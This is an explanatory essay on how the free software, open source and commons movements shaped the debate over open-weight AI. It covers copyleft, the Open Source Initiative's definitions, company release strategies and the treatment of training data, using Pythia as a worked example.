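# How the open source and commons movements shaped the debate over AI openness

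## Free software, open source and the commons

The debate over openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is about how much of an AI system its developers should share. The core of such a system is a model, which anyone can run if they have its code and its weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and the model is then called open-weight, whatever else they withhold. Others keep the weights private and offer the model only through their own service, which makes it closed. Companies, governments, programmers and researchers who worry about catastrophic misuse disagree sharply over which models should have open weights.

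In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) trace much of the vocabulary of the debate over AI openness to open source software, and warn that not all the benefits people associate with open source carry over to AI. Open source split off from the free software movement of the 1980s, and a commons movement applied similar ideas to culture and knowledge.

### The four freedoms and copyleft

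Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free software movement, dates its campaign to 1983 in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*. A year later he and others began writing GNU, an operating system that anyone could share and change. "Free" referred to liberty, and a free program may cost money. In the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* the test is whether a program's users have four freedoms:

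- freedom 0, to run the program as they wish, for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it;
- freedom 2, to redistribute copies;
- freedom 3, to distribute copies of their modified versions.

The freedoms are numbered from 0 because the GNU Project already had three, numbered from 1, when its members noticed that they had left out the most basic one. Freedom 0 covers business use and purposes the author dislikes, because only the user's purpose counts.

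Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on access to source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into the program a machine runs. The GNU Project defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in", and deliberately scrambled code does not qualify. This definition is much harder to apply to AI models than to other software.

The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains why its members did not put their programs in the public domain, which could also have granted all four freedoms. A middleman can alter a public-domain program and sell the result as a proprietary product, whose buyers get none of the original freedoms. Copyleft prevents this by using copyright law, which forbids people to copy or adapt a work without the owner's permission. The programmer keeps the copyright and grants everybody permission on the condition that whoever passes the program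 on, changed or unchanged, does so under the same terms. A company that ships a modified version but withholds the source code breaks this condition and so has no permission to distribute the program.

The condition also works inside firms. An employer may want to turn a programmer's improvements into a product of its own, but the GNU Project reports that it usually releases them as free software once it learns that it cannot lawfully distribute them any other way. The main copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), dates from 1989. A later variant, the Affero GPL, covers programs run on servers, because a condition on copying has no effect when users never receive a copy. Copyleft is optional, and plenty of free software carries permissive licences, which let others build closed products from it.

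Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that copyleft held because rewriting a large program from scratch cost more than complying with the licence, an economic reason that its users seldom discussed. AI coding tools are lowering the cost of rewriting. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who had long maintained chardet, a library that detects character encodings, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days. He moved it from a copyleft licence to a permissive one. An analysis found structural overlap of under 1.3% with earlier versions. The library's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well to claim an independent rewrite. The dispute had not reached a court when Hatta wrote, so the episode shows that rewriting has become cheaper but does not yet settle whether such a relicensing is lawful.

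### "Open source" and its practical case

The phrase "open source software" came out of a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and AI. In late 1997 the Foresight Institute, in Los Altos, California, was holding weekly meetings on computer security. According to the institute's *1998*, its members had concluded that the long-term safety of both technologies depended on secure and reliable software, and they thought freely shareable source code was a promising way to achieve it. The term therefore came partly from a concern for the safety of advanced technology, even though open source advocates and AI safety researchers later quarreled.

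Christine Peterson, then the institute's executive director, wanted a name for free software that would not make newcomers think of price. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, she says the occasion was the browser company Netscape's decision to release its code. By her account, an ally used her phrase while discussing something else at a strategy meeting on 5 February 1998, and a few minutes later another participant used it without noticing. The Open Source Initiative (2006), the body set up that month to promote the term, dates the meeting to 3 February. Readers of Peterson's article pointed out that the company Caldera had announced an "open source code model" for its DOS software in 1996, though broad use of the phrase dates from 1998.

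The accounts also differ on motive. Peterson recalls confusion about the term "free software" at the Foresight meetings, but no political objection to it. The Open Source Initiative writes that the strategists wanted to set their business case apart from a label with a philosophical and political focus. Stallman is more critical, saying that talk of ethics made some people uneasy and that the leaders of open source decided to keep quiet about it. All three accounts can be right, since they describe different people in different settings, and the Initiative concedes most of Stallman's point in its own history.

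The new body took its definition from the guidelines that volunteers had written in 1997 for Debian, a free operating system, and removed the references to Debian. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets out ten criteria for a licence. The licence must allow people to redistribute the software, cover source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and permit modified versions. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Criterion 6 forbids restrictions on any field of endeavour and gives business and genetic research as examples. The drafters' stated reason for criterion 6 was that they wanted companies to join in, and a licence that barred business use would have kept them away.

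Many AI licences fail those two criteria. *Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype* (Zacchiroli, 2025) quotes the licence for Meta's Llama models, which required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to request a licence from Meta. It also quotes a family of "responsible AI" licences, known as RAIL, that forbid users to spread false information in order to harm others. Few people would defend that conduct, but the restriction still disqualifies the licence, because the movements hold that such limits belong in law. Likewise, an open source licence may remind people to obey export controls but may not make obedience a condition of use, and the GNU Project holds that developers must refuse to impose any such condition that has real effect.

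The free software and open source movements approve almost the same programs, but for different reasons. Stallman illustrates the difference by imagining a proprietary program that works very well. A pure open source enthusiast would be surprised that anyone managed it without open development and would ask for a copy. A free software activist would turn it down and support work on a free replacement. The practical case for open source therefore depends on results, and evidence that closed development works better, or that release does serious harm, directly weakens it. The moral case for free software is much less vulnerable to that evidence, but it offers less to people who do not already share its values.

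Eric Raymond, a programmer and the Initiative's first president, made the best-known practical argument in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which he first presented at a Linux conference that May. Linux is the kernel, or central program, of an operating system that volunteers around the world built in the open under Linus Torvalds. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond writes, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His fuller, more careful claim is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem, and the repair will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds added that these are often two different people and that finding the problem is harder.

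Raymond's argument rests on division of labour. Different users test a program in different ways and with different tools, and people looking for bugs hardly need to coordinate, so a project can add more of them with little extra overhead. His evidence was that Linux had not been overwhelmed by bugs despite its many contributors, along with a project he ran himself as a test. This is thin support for a law. The claim also assumes that people can read the code and will report what they find to maintainers who can fix it. The argument leaves out attackers, who would read the same code and keep quiet about its flaws, and much of the dispute over AI is about what happens once they are considered.

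### Peer production and the governed commons

The success of Linux puzzled economists as well as programmers. Standard theory, following the economist Ronald Coase, held that work is organised either through trade in a market or by managers in a firm, depending on which costs less to arrange. Linux contributors mostly followed neither prices nor managers. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, Benkler (2002) proposed a third way, which he called commons-based peer production. People look over a shared body of work, choose tasks they think they are suited to, and submit the results for some form of review. The advantage is better information, since people often know better than any manager what they are good at and what they feel like doing.

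Benkler argued that peer production depends on three conditions. The job must divide into modules that people can do independently. Most modules must be small, so that people need little motivation to do one; in one of his examples, tens of thousands of volunteers mapped craters on Mars in five-minute stints. Combining the modules and weeding out bad contributions must also take little effort. He thought novels would be hard to write this way, and he expressly denied that peer production would replace firms or markets.

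Peer production also depends on affordable equipment. For over 150 years, presses, film and broadcasting required heavy investment, so production depended on those who could fund it. Peer production spread when cheap personal computers gave ordinary people the equipment they needed. Training a highly capable AI model again requires heavy investment. Paris and colleagues observe that only a limited number of organisations have the resources, so publishing code and knowledge does not by itself distribute the capability. To do for AI what they did for Linux, volunteers would need a source of computing hardware.

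The term "commons" was already used in the study of fisheries, forests and irrigation. Many economists had assumed that people who share such a resource will ruin it unless the state takes it over or someone owns it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found many groups that had managed shared resources well. She looked for the particular rules behind their success but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. Instead, she identified more general principles that the lasting arrangements shared. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource and where its boundaries were. The users had a say in the rules, and the rules suited local conditions. Monitors answered to the users or were users themselves, and penalties for breaking a rule began low and rose with repetition. Groups also had cheap ways to settle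 disputes, and governments left them room to govern themselves. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later analysed over 100 studies that had assessed these principles and found that about two-thirds supported them.

Ostrom's commons has rules, and it can be depleted as a fishery can, whereas copying a program such as Linux does not use it up. Benkler noted that the research on successful commons mostly concerned fairly limited groups and could not fully explain open projects on the internet. The word "commons" is still used in both senses. Zacchiroli, a long-time free software activist, uses it for resources open to every member of society. People closer to Ostrom use it for something a community shares under rules it makes and enforces. Published weights with no rules attached are a commons in Zacchiroli's sense but hardly in Ostrom's.

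Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes licences for creative works, openly borrowed from software. It grew out of a court case in which the law professor Lawrence Lessig represented Eric Eldred, who published works online as their copyrights expired, in a challenge to an American law that prolonged existing copyrights. They lost at the Supreme Court. Both men were among the founders of Creative Commons in 2001, and it issued its first licences in December 2002. Authors can choose whether to require credit and whether to allow commercial use and changes, or they can give up all their rights by dedicating the work to the public domain. At the launch, the executive director said that the free and open source software movements had in large part inspired the model (Creative Commons, 2002).

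The founders of Creative Commons borrowed the software movements' method, in which owners use their existing rights and the law does not have to change, but they did not adopt the ban on restricting use. From the start, authors could choose a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A software licence with that term would fail both the four freedoms and the Open Source Definition.

### The parts of a model

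All these licences depend on people being able to identify what they cover, which is harder with an AI system. Zacchiroli divides such a system into four parts and calls even that a great simplification.

| Part | What it is | What it lets people do | What it lacks as "source code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or other examples the model learns from | Inspect what went into the model | The procedure that turned the examples into a model |
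| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and adjust the weights | Repeat or alter the procedure, given data and computing power | Everything the model learned |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Run the model, and train it further | Any readable account of how the numbers arose |
| Running code | The program that loads the weights and computes an answer | Operate the model | Any use without the weights |

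Each part can be divided further. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) separate the code that cleans the data from the code that loads it and the code that generates artificial examples in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest private. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) makes the same point about the programs that build the dataset, train the model and run it. A developer who says "We have opened our model" could therefore mean very different things.

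The old test for source code, which defines it as the preferred form for making changes, gives no single answer for AI models because the preferred form depends on the change. Someone who wants a model to write in the style of a law firm will usually fine-tune it, training the existing weights a little further, and does not need the original data. But Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, see no easy way to remove a person's records from a model short of retraining it, which requires the data. They ask whether the dataset or the model itself should count as the source, and leave the question open.

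Hatta argues that the problem is more basic. Copyleft worked because source code corresponds to the running program, so a person with the source and the right tools can rebuild the program and check that nobody has slipped anything in. A trained model depends on its data and code, the settings of the training run, the random numbers drawn, the software tools, and even the hardware. A second training run may therefore not produce identical weights, even if the release includes every documented ingredient. The obstacle is practical, though. Hatta cites Chen and colleagues, who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and controlling the sources of randomness. For the largest models, the main barrier is the cost of training twice.

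### Three kinds of trace

Similar wording is weak evidence that one movement shaped another. Even the origin of the Open Source Definition is uncertain. Stallman holds that it derives indirectly from the free software criteria, but a contributor to the forum thread *Recounting the history of Open Source*, drawing on a discussion among early Debian members, concluded that the people who wrote Debian's guidelines seemed barely aware of those criteria. The same contributor found only two freedoms in the GNU newsletter of February 1986, and a third in 1996. Claims about influence on the AI debate need firmer evidence, which can take three forms: shared people and organisations, borrowed licences and texts, and borrowed arguments.

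Shared people and organisations are the easiest connections to find. Brian Behlendorf attended the Foresight meeting of 2 February 1998, joined the first board of the Open Source Initiative, and in 2024 co-wrote a framework for openness in AI with Basdevant and colleagues. The other authors included the Initiative's Stefano Maffulli, Yann LeCun of Meta, and several people from Mozilla, the organisation that grew out of Netscape's release of its source code. This overlap proves contact, but it cannot settle whether the movement's veterans persuaded Meta or Meta found them useful.

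Borrowed licences and texts are better evidence because their wording can be compared directly. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI requires that people be able to use, study, modify and share a system, but does not require release of the full training data. Those four requirements are nearly the same as the free software list. *The Model Openness Framework* (White and colleagues, 2024) grades models by how many of their parts are public, and requires a licence approved by the Initiative for the code that runs or evaluates a model. This gives the Initiative, which dates from 1998, a direct role in deciding what counts as open in AI.

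Borrowed arguments are the hardest to trace, since two people can reach the same thought separately. When Basdevant and colleagues list the benefits of openness in AI, they include the discovery of bugs and security faults through "widespread scrutiny". Behlendorf and Maffulli are among the authors, so it is reasonable to guess that the argument came from Raymond. It may not hold for AI models, because Raymond's volunteers could read the source code, whereas, as Hatta observes, nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it.

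## The developers' and companies' case for open weights

The first promises of openness in AI were about research and did not mention weights. In December 2015 a group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Academic scientists had published in this way for generations. The announcement does not mention the four freedoms or any licence, and at most it borrows loosely from the software movements' argument about the value of shared work.

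Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's two chairmen, added an argument that the software movements had not made. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse of AI is to "empower as many people as possible" to have it, so that no small group holds a unique power. Stallman wanted users to control their own programs and Raymond wanted programs with fewer bugs, whereas Musk wanted the many holders of a powerful technology to restrain one another. Companies that release weights still make this argument.

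OpenAI hedged its promise from the start. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the announcement with the hope that AI will spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website reads only "as possible". On an early page about its mission, OpenAI ruled out secrecy for private benefit but expected to keep some technologies private for safety one day. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI came closer. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk. The later secrecy was therefore less of a reversal than critics often suggest, though what OpenAI did in 2020 is hard to reconcile with its promise not to keep secrets for private benefit.

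### From papers to weights

In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, a language model far larger than GPT-2, whose weights it had released in stages. It sold access to GPT-3 through a commercial service and, as VentureBeat reported, gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. On 3 July the programmer Connor Leahy suggested in an online chat group that its members give OpenAI "a run for their money like the good ol' days", and Leo Gao replied that he was serious about the idea. The EleutherAI *FAQ* dates EleutherAI's beginning to this exchange and traces its name to the ancient Greek word for liberty.

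Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text. Between 2021 and early 2022 they released a series of models ending with GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest English-language model that anyone could download. It had 20 billion parameters, or individual weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so the volunteers never reproduced GPT-3 at full size.

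The clearest evidence that AI developers borrowed an argument from open source comes from EleutherAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, compare the group's way of working to the development of Linux, cite Raymond's book and repeat his line that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They apply it to research carried out in public, where strangers could read the code and the discussion and point out mistakes. This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to audit a model by reading its weights, which nobody can do, but it also gives no reason to think that published weights are safer.

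The group's experience is also relevant to Benkler's account of peer production. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers lost interest, delivered late or failed to deliver. The members also did not own the hardware to train a large model, so even the least commercial project in this history depended on companies with an interest in wider use of AI. Its donors included CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, which rent out computing power, and a Google programme that lends its AI chips to researchers.

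In its post on why it would release a large language model, EleutherAI gave three reasons. It said that some safety research, especially on a model's inner workings, requires the weights. It argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had come with the paper describing it, because the paper showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model. It also argued that limiting access would not protect the public from machine-written propaganda, since "security through obscurity is not security". The phrase comes from computer security, where engineers distrust any system that is safe only while its design stays secret. The members were judging the models of the day, and said they would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters because no one could know what it might do. Leahy later founded a safety company and campaigned for strict limits on advanced AI.

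Developers also needed somewhere to publish weights, and Hugging Face, a company founded in 2016, became the main host. People called it "the GitHub of machine learning" after the site where most open source programmers keep their code. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told VentureBeat that the analogy was accurate. He also warned against leaving machine learning in the hands of a few companies. The company's debt to open source, which Delangue acknowledged, has more to do with how programmers shared code than with the licences they used.

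In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, its first widely used family of models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week someone had leaked the weights online for anyone to download. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, soon wrote software that ran the smaller models on a laptop, and a Stanford team fine-tuned one into a passable chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. This experimentation looked much like what Raymond had described, though it began with a breach of Meta's terms.

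In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote at the time that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Meta had seen from the leak how much outsiders would do with its models, but this does not prove that the leak caused the change of policy. Meta had already shared weights with researchers in 2022. It took its argument about outside developers from open source but wrote its own licence, which included the 700-million-user threshold that the Open Source Definition does not allow.

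The older organisations joined the campaign that autumn. *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers* (Surman and Draief, 2023) had already drawn a parallel with Mozilla's past and announced a community to build open source AI tools independently of the large technology companies. At the end of October, as governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety, Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which drew 1,821 signatures. The link between the older movements and the AI debate here is the people who took part in both. Brian Behlendorf signed for the Linux Foundation, Stefano Maffulli for the Open Source Initiative and Catherine Stihler for Creative Commons, alongside Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tim O'Reilly, whose company published Raymond's book,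 also signed.

The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that people can abuse proprietary technology too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They said they had seen this "time and time again" but gave no examples. They also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open source AI. The statement is good evidence that the old movements and the new companies were allied, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on which weights to publish.

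Zuckerberg made the fullest use of the movement's history in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He recalled that large technology companies had each developed a closed version of Unix, and that Linux overtook these versions because it was cheaper, developers could change it, and many people improved it. He expected AI to follow the same course. He also wrote that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" because it keeps power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

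Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama with Linux holds for how the software is distributed but not for how it is produced. The argument he borrowed was true of Linux because of its licence and the way people worked on it, and Llama differed in both. Thousands of people write Linux, and others could continue from the same source code if its leaders gave up, whereas Meta alone trained Llama. Outsiders could make variants of a finished model and improve the software around it, but they could not build its successor without the data and a great deal of money. Linux is also under a copyleft licence, the GPL, while Meta's licence reserved rights to Meta.

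### What users gain from weights

The practical case is independent of that history. Most of it follows from the fact that anyone with the weights can run the model without asking its developer.

Cost is the main consideration for many businesses. Only the developer of a closed model, or a partner it chooses, can sell access to it, so the developer sets the price. Any computing company can host an open-weight model if the model's licence permits it. When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, seven hosting services offered the model on the first day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). These services all sell the same model, so they have to compete on price and speed. A customer with a narrow task can also save money by fine-tuning a small model instead of paying for a large one.

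Users can train an open-weight model on their own documents, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or combine it with other models. A closed service may allow some fine-tuning, but the provider decides how much and keeps the resulting model on its own machines.

A hospital or law firm may be unable to send its records to another company. Open weights let it run the model itself, so the records stay on its own computers. Using a model hosted by another company can reduce privacy. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes policies under which Meta may train its systems on nearly every interaction people have with its assistant.

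Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internals, change parts of it and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Researchers who study a closed model see only its answers, and the provider may alter it between experiments. For its Pythia models, EleutherAI released copies saved at many points in training and the order of the training data, so that others could study how abilities develop. Most company releases do not support such research, which needs more than the final weights.

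The last advantage is freedom from a single supplier. A provider can raise its prices, retire a model, or cut a customer off, but a customer who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. This protection covers only the current model. A business that built its products on Llama had no claim on whatever Meta trained next, and the field moves so fast that a model loses much of its value within a year or two.

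All five advantages are real, and all but the fourth require only the weights, the code to run them and an acceptable licence. Companies can therefore make this case in full while keeping their training data private. A free software activist would say that it leaves out the main purpose of openness, which is to let users understand and control what they run.

### Why a company gives a model away

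Training a leading model is expensive, so a company needs a reason to publish its weights. The usual explanation comes from the economics of complements, products that people use together, such as cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002) the programmer Joel Spolsky used this to explain why large companies were paying for open source software. IBM, for example, sold consulting, and free software left its clients with more to spend on consultants.

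An invented example shows how the same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a task takes $1 of computing, and the developer of a closed model charges $3 for it. Customers order 100 tasks and spend $300, of which $100 pays for computing and $200 goes to the developer. Then a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model. Any host can offer it, so competition pushes the price down towards $1. If the price reaches $1 and customers order 250 tasks, they spend $250, all of it on computing. Total spending falls and the developer loses its $200, but sellers of chips and computing take in $250 instead of $100.

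The gain depends on demand growing as the price falls, and on the free model being good enough to replace the paid one. When both conditions hold, firms that make their money from products and services used with the model have a reason to release weights or pay others to do so, while firms that sell access to their models have a reason to keep their weights private.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has the clearest commercial reason to support open weights. It earns money whichever model a customer runs, and it has more customers when many companies develop models than when only three do. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put at about 86 times revenue. That implies revenue of about $150 million a year, so Nvidia was paying mostly for something other than the platform's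 current income. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, said the platform had more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had recently co-written an industry letter in favour of open weights. He promised that Hugging Face would support every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. The promise is believable because Nvidia's business grows with the whole field, but the company might have less reason to keep it if a rival's chips became the better choice for the models on the site.

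Cloud companies are in a similar position because they rent out the machines that run open models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered the weights of Muse Spark Open for download, but each also has an interest in closed models, which it develops or backs.

The link is less direct for Meta, which makes its money from advertising. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving one away cost it little. He added that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta had also published its server and data centre designs years before, and by his account it saved billions of dollars when suppliers adopted them as a standard. He hoped that outside programmers would similarly save Meta money by making Llama cheaper to run. More capable and cheaper models would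 in turn help Meta fill its services with things people want to look at, and it sells advertisements alongside them. The company says little about this last step. PPC Land found no mention of advertising in Zuckerberg's 2026 essay on the future of AI, which is more than 6,500 words long.

The benefits to users are real even when a company releases open weights for commercial reasons. But such a company is likely to stop releasing them once it begins to sell access to its models, or once its best model is worth more as a product than as a complement to its other products.

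### Promises and conduct

Meta's conduct over the following two years fits that prediction fairly well. Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In April 2024 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025, after Meta had set up a new and very expensive research division, he cited new safety concerns and wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Meta kept the division's first Muse models closed.

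Zuckerberg changed direction again in August 2026 with Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he argued that safety comes from a balance of power. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would win unjustly, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity and to AI as a whole, an argument close to Musk's in 2015. He announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models" and told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discussed. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he also called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

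The balance-of-power argument supports wide access, which does not require open weights. Most of the essay is about personal agents that Meta would run for billions of people, free or at a price set by auction. Users would have powerful AI, but Meta would still decide what it does and when it changes. These plans also undercut the 2024 claim that selling access was not Meta's business.

Muse Spark Open followed in October. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta says it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers working together. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, though behind the best Chinese ones. Days earlier, Meta had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Lambert thinks the open release was most likely a version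 of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Muse Spark 1.3 was already out by then.

Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms". Lambert found that it contains almost every restriction he had criticised in earlier AI licences. Products must display the words "Built with Muse". A company that deploys the model and takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement. All users must accept a policy on permitted uses, which alone would disqualify the licence under the Open Source Definition. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on those outputs. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had defended that practice, known as distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

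Safety may explain part of this pattern. Meta gave the open version additional training against misuse and says it met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. But a revenue threshold and a compulsory badge do not protect anyone from a dangerous model. Meta appears to have set those terms because it wants both the reach of an open release and a share of the money others make from it.

In January 2025, days after a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model had alarmed American investors, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an online question session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue was not their highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and presented them as a complement to its paid services.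 It released GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days later. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that the Open Source Initiative had approved long before for ordinary software, but did not publish the training data.

DeepSeek, the laboratory that had prompted Altman's remark, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the oldest and shortest permissive licences, and expressly allowed others to train models on R1's outputs. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained his reasons to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary lead in a fast-moving technology, and that a company's lasting advantage is what its team has learned. He called open source more a matter of culture than of commerce, and said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, while its engineers took pride in seeing others follow their work,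 which helped with recruitment.

Liang's remarks about pride resemble Raymond's view that programmers work for the respect of their peers, but a manager who needs to hire engineers could easily arrive at the same idea independently. The licence is firmer evidence of influence, since DeepSeek took its text directly from a software licence. DeepSeek could also afford the policy because High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, paid its bills, so it did not depend on sales of its models.

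Other Chinese developers have more ordinary reasons. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, sells cloud computing, so like Nvidia it gains when more people run AI. A laboratory behind the leaders also gives up little by publishing its weights, because few customers pay for a second-best closed model. Foreign businesses that would never send their data to a server in China may also be willing to run Chinese weights on their own machines. These reasons weaken as a developer succeeds, as they did for Meta. Lambert notes that the developer of Kimi, a popular line of Chinese models, has also tried requiring products to display the Kimi name, and that prominent open-weight developers now use revenue thresholds to claim a share of what hosting companies earn.

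## The software freedom movement's demand for training data

A company that publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence gives users nearly all the practical benefits claimed for openness, but many veterans of free software and open source think it still holds back too much. They want any developer who calls a model open source to publish the training data as well, because a model's behaviour depends largely on the text or images it learned from, and often only the developer knows what those were. Their dispute with the companies, and with one another, reached its height over the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved in October 2024.

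### How OSI wrote its definition

In 2022, OSI began asking what the old test for source code, the "preferred form" for making changes, meant for AI. Early the next year it proposed to work on the answer until 2025, in a process like the one that had produced version 3 of the GPL. According to OSI, the partners it approached all thought this was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning in the meantime, or that European regulators would define it without the community. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024 and added two conditions. The definition needed support from people who develop, deploy and use AI and from people affected by AI's decisions, and some existing systems had to meet it. The second condition largely decided the question of training data, because few developers of well-known models were publishing theirs.

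In the first stage, which caused little trouble, participants at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa in late 2023 reworded the four freedoms for AI systems. OSI said the aim was to carry over the Free Software Foundation's list.

The next stage was much more contentious. In February 2024, four groups of volunteers each examined one AI system and voted on which parts of it people need to exercise each freedom, using a list of parts from a draft of the Model Openness Framework. They rated the weights and the code for training and running the model "required", the code for preparing the data "likely required", and the training datasets only "maybe required". OSI then set its cutoff between "likely" and "maybe", which left out the datasets. It admits that the choice was arbitrary and says it wanted to test whether a definition without the datasets would let in models, such as Llama,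 that plainly were not open source.

Volunteers reviewed 13 systems that their developers described as open. Most reviewers could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Among the results the Open Source Initiative (OSI) did collect, EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would pass with a different licence. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts.

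Critics on OSI's forum accused Meta's employees of voting to keep training data out of the definition's requirements. Two Meta employees were in the Llama 2 group, along with Zacchiroli and Mo Zhou, a Debian developer. That group's ballot also had a "-1" option that the other ballots lacked, though OSI says it recounted without the negative votes and reached the same result. The final definition does not cover Llama. A stronger criticism is that OSI gathered 18 experts in Paris to discuss training data, the most disputed question, less than three weeks before it published the definition, and their recommendations went into a separate white paper.

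The finished definition has three requirements, which the lawyer Kyle Mitchell quotes in full in *Open Source When We Say So*. The developer must publish the model's weights and other settings. It must publish the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that shows how it processed and filtered the data. It must also publish "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but the data itself can stay private. OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) summarises the rule more strictly, as requiring the complete data or, where the developer cannot distribute it, information that would let others reproduce it. The clause Mitchell quotes does not require developers to publish the data they can distribute, so a developer that prefers to keep such data private would apparently still qualify.

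Mitchell's own objection is to the authority the definition gives OSI. It calls for "OSI-approved" terms, whereas the 1998 definition for software did not mention OSI. A new licence that let everyone do anything would therefore not make a model open source until OSI approved it.

### Testing Pythia for its preferred form

Both sides in the argument over data appeal to the preferred-form test. Applying it to a real system shows where they disagree, and Pythia is a good example because EleutherAI published nearly everything about it. Its training data, the Pile, takes up about 19 times as much space compressed as all of Wikipedia does uncompressed, based on figures that Maffulli gave as OSI's director in *The importance of Open Source AI and the challenges of liberating data* (2023).

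| Part of Pythia | Changes for which a programmer would want it | What OSI's definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Teaching the finished model a new style or skill by fine-tuning | Publication |
| Running code | Making the model faster, or moving it to other hardware | Publication |
| Training code | Altering the model's size or the way it learns | Publication |
| Code that prepares the data | Changing the rules for filtering the text | Publication |
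| Training data (the Pile) | Removing a person's records, or correcting errors at their source | A description good enough to build something equivalent |

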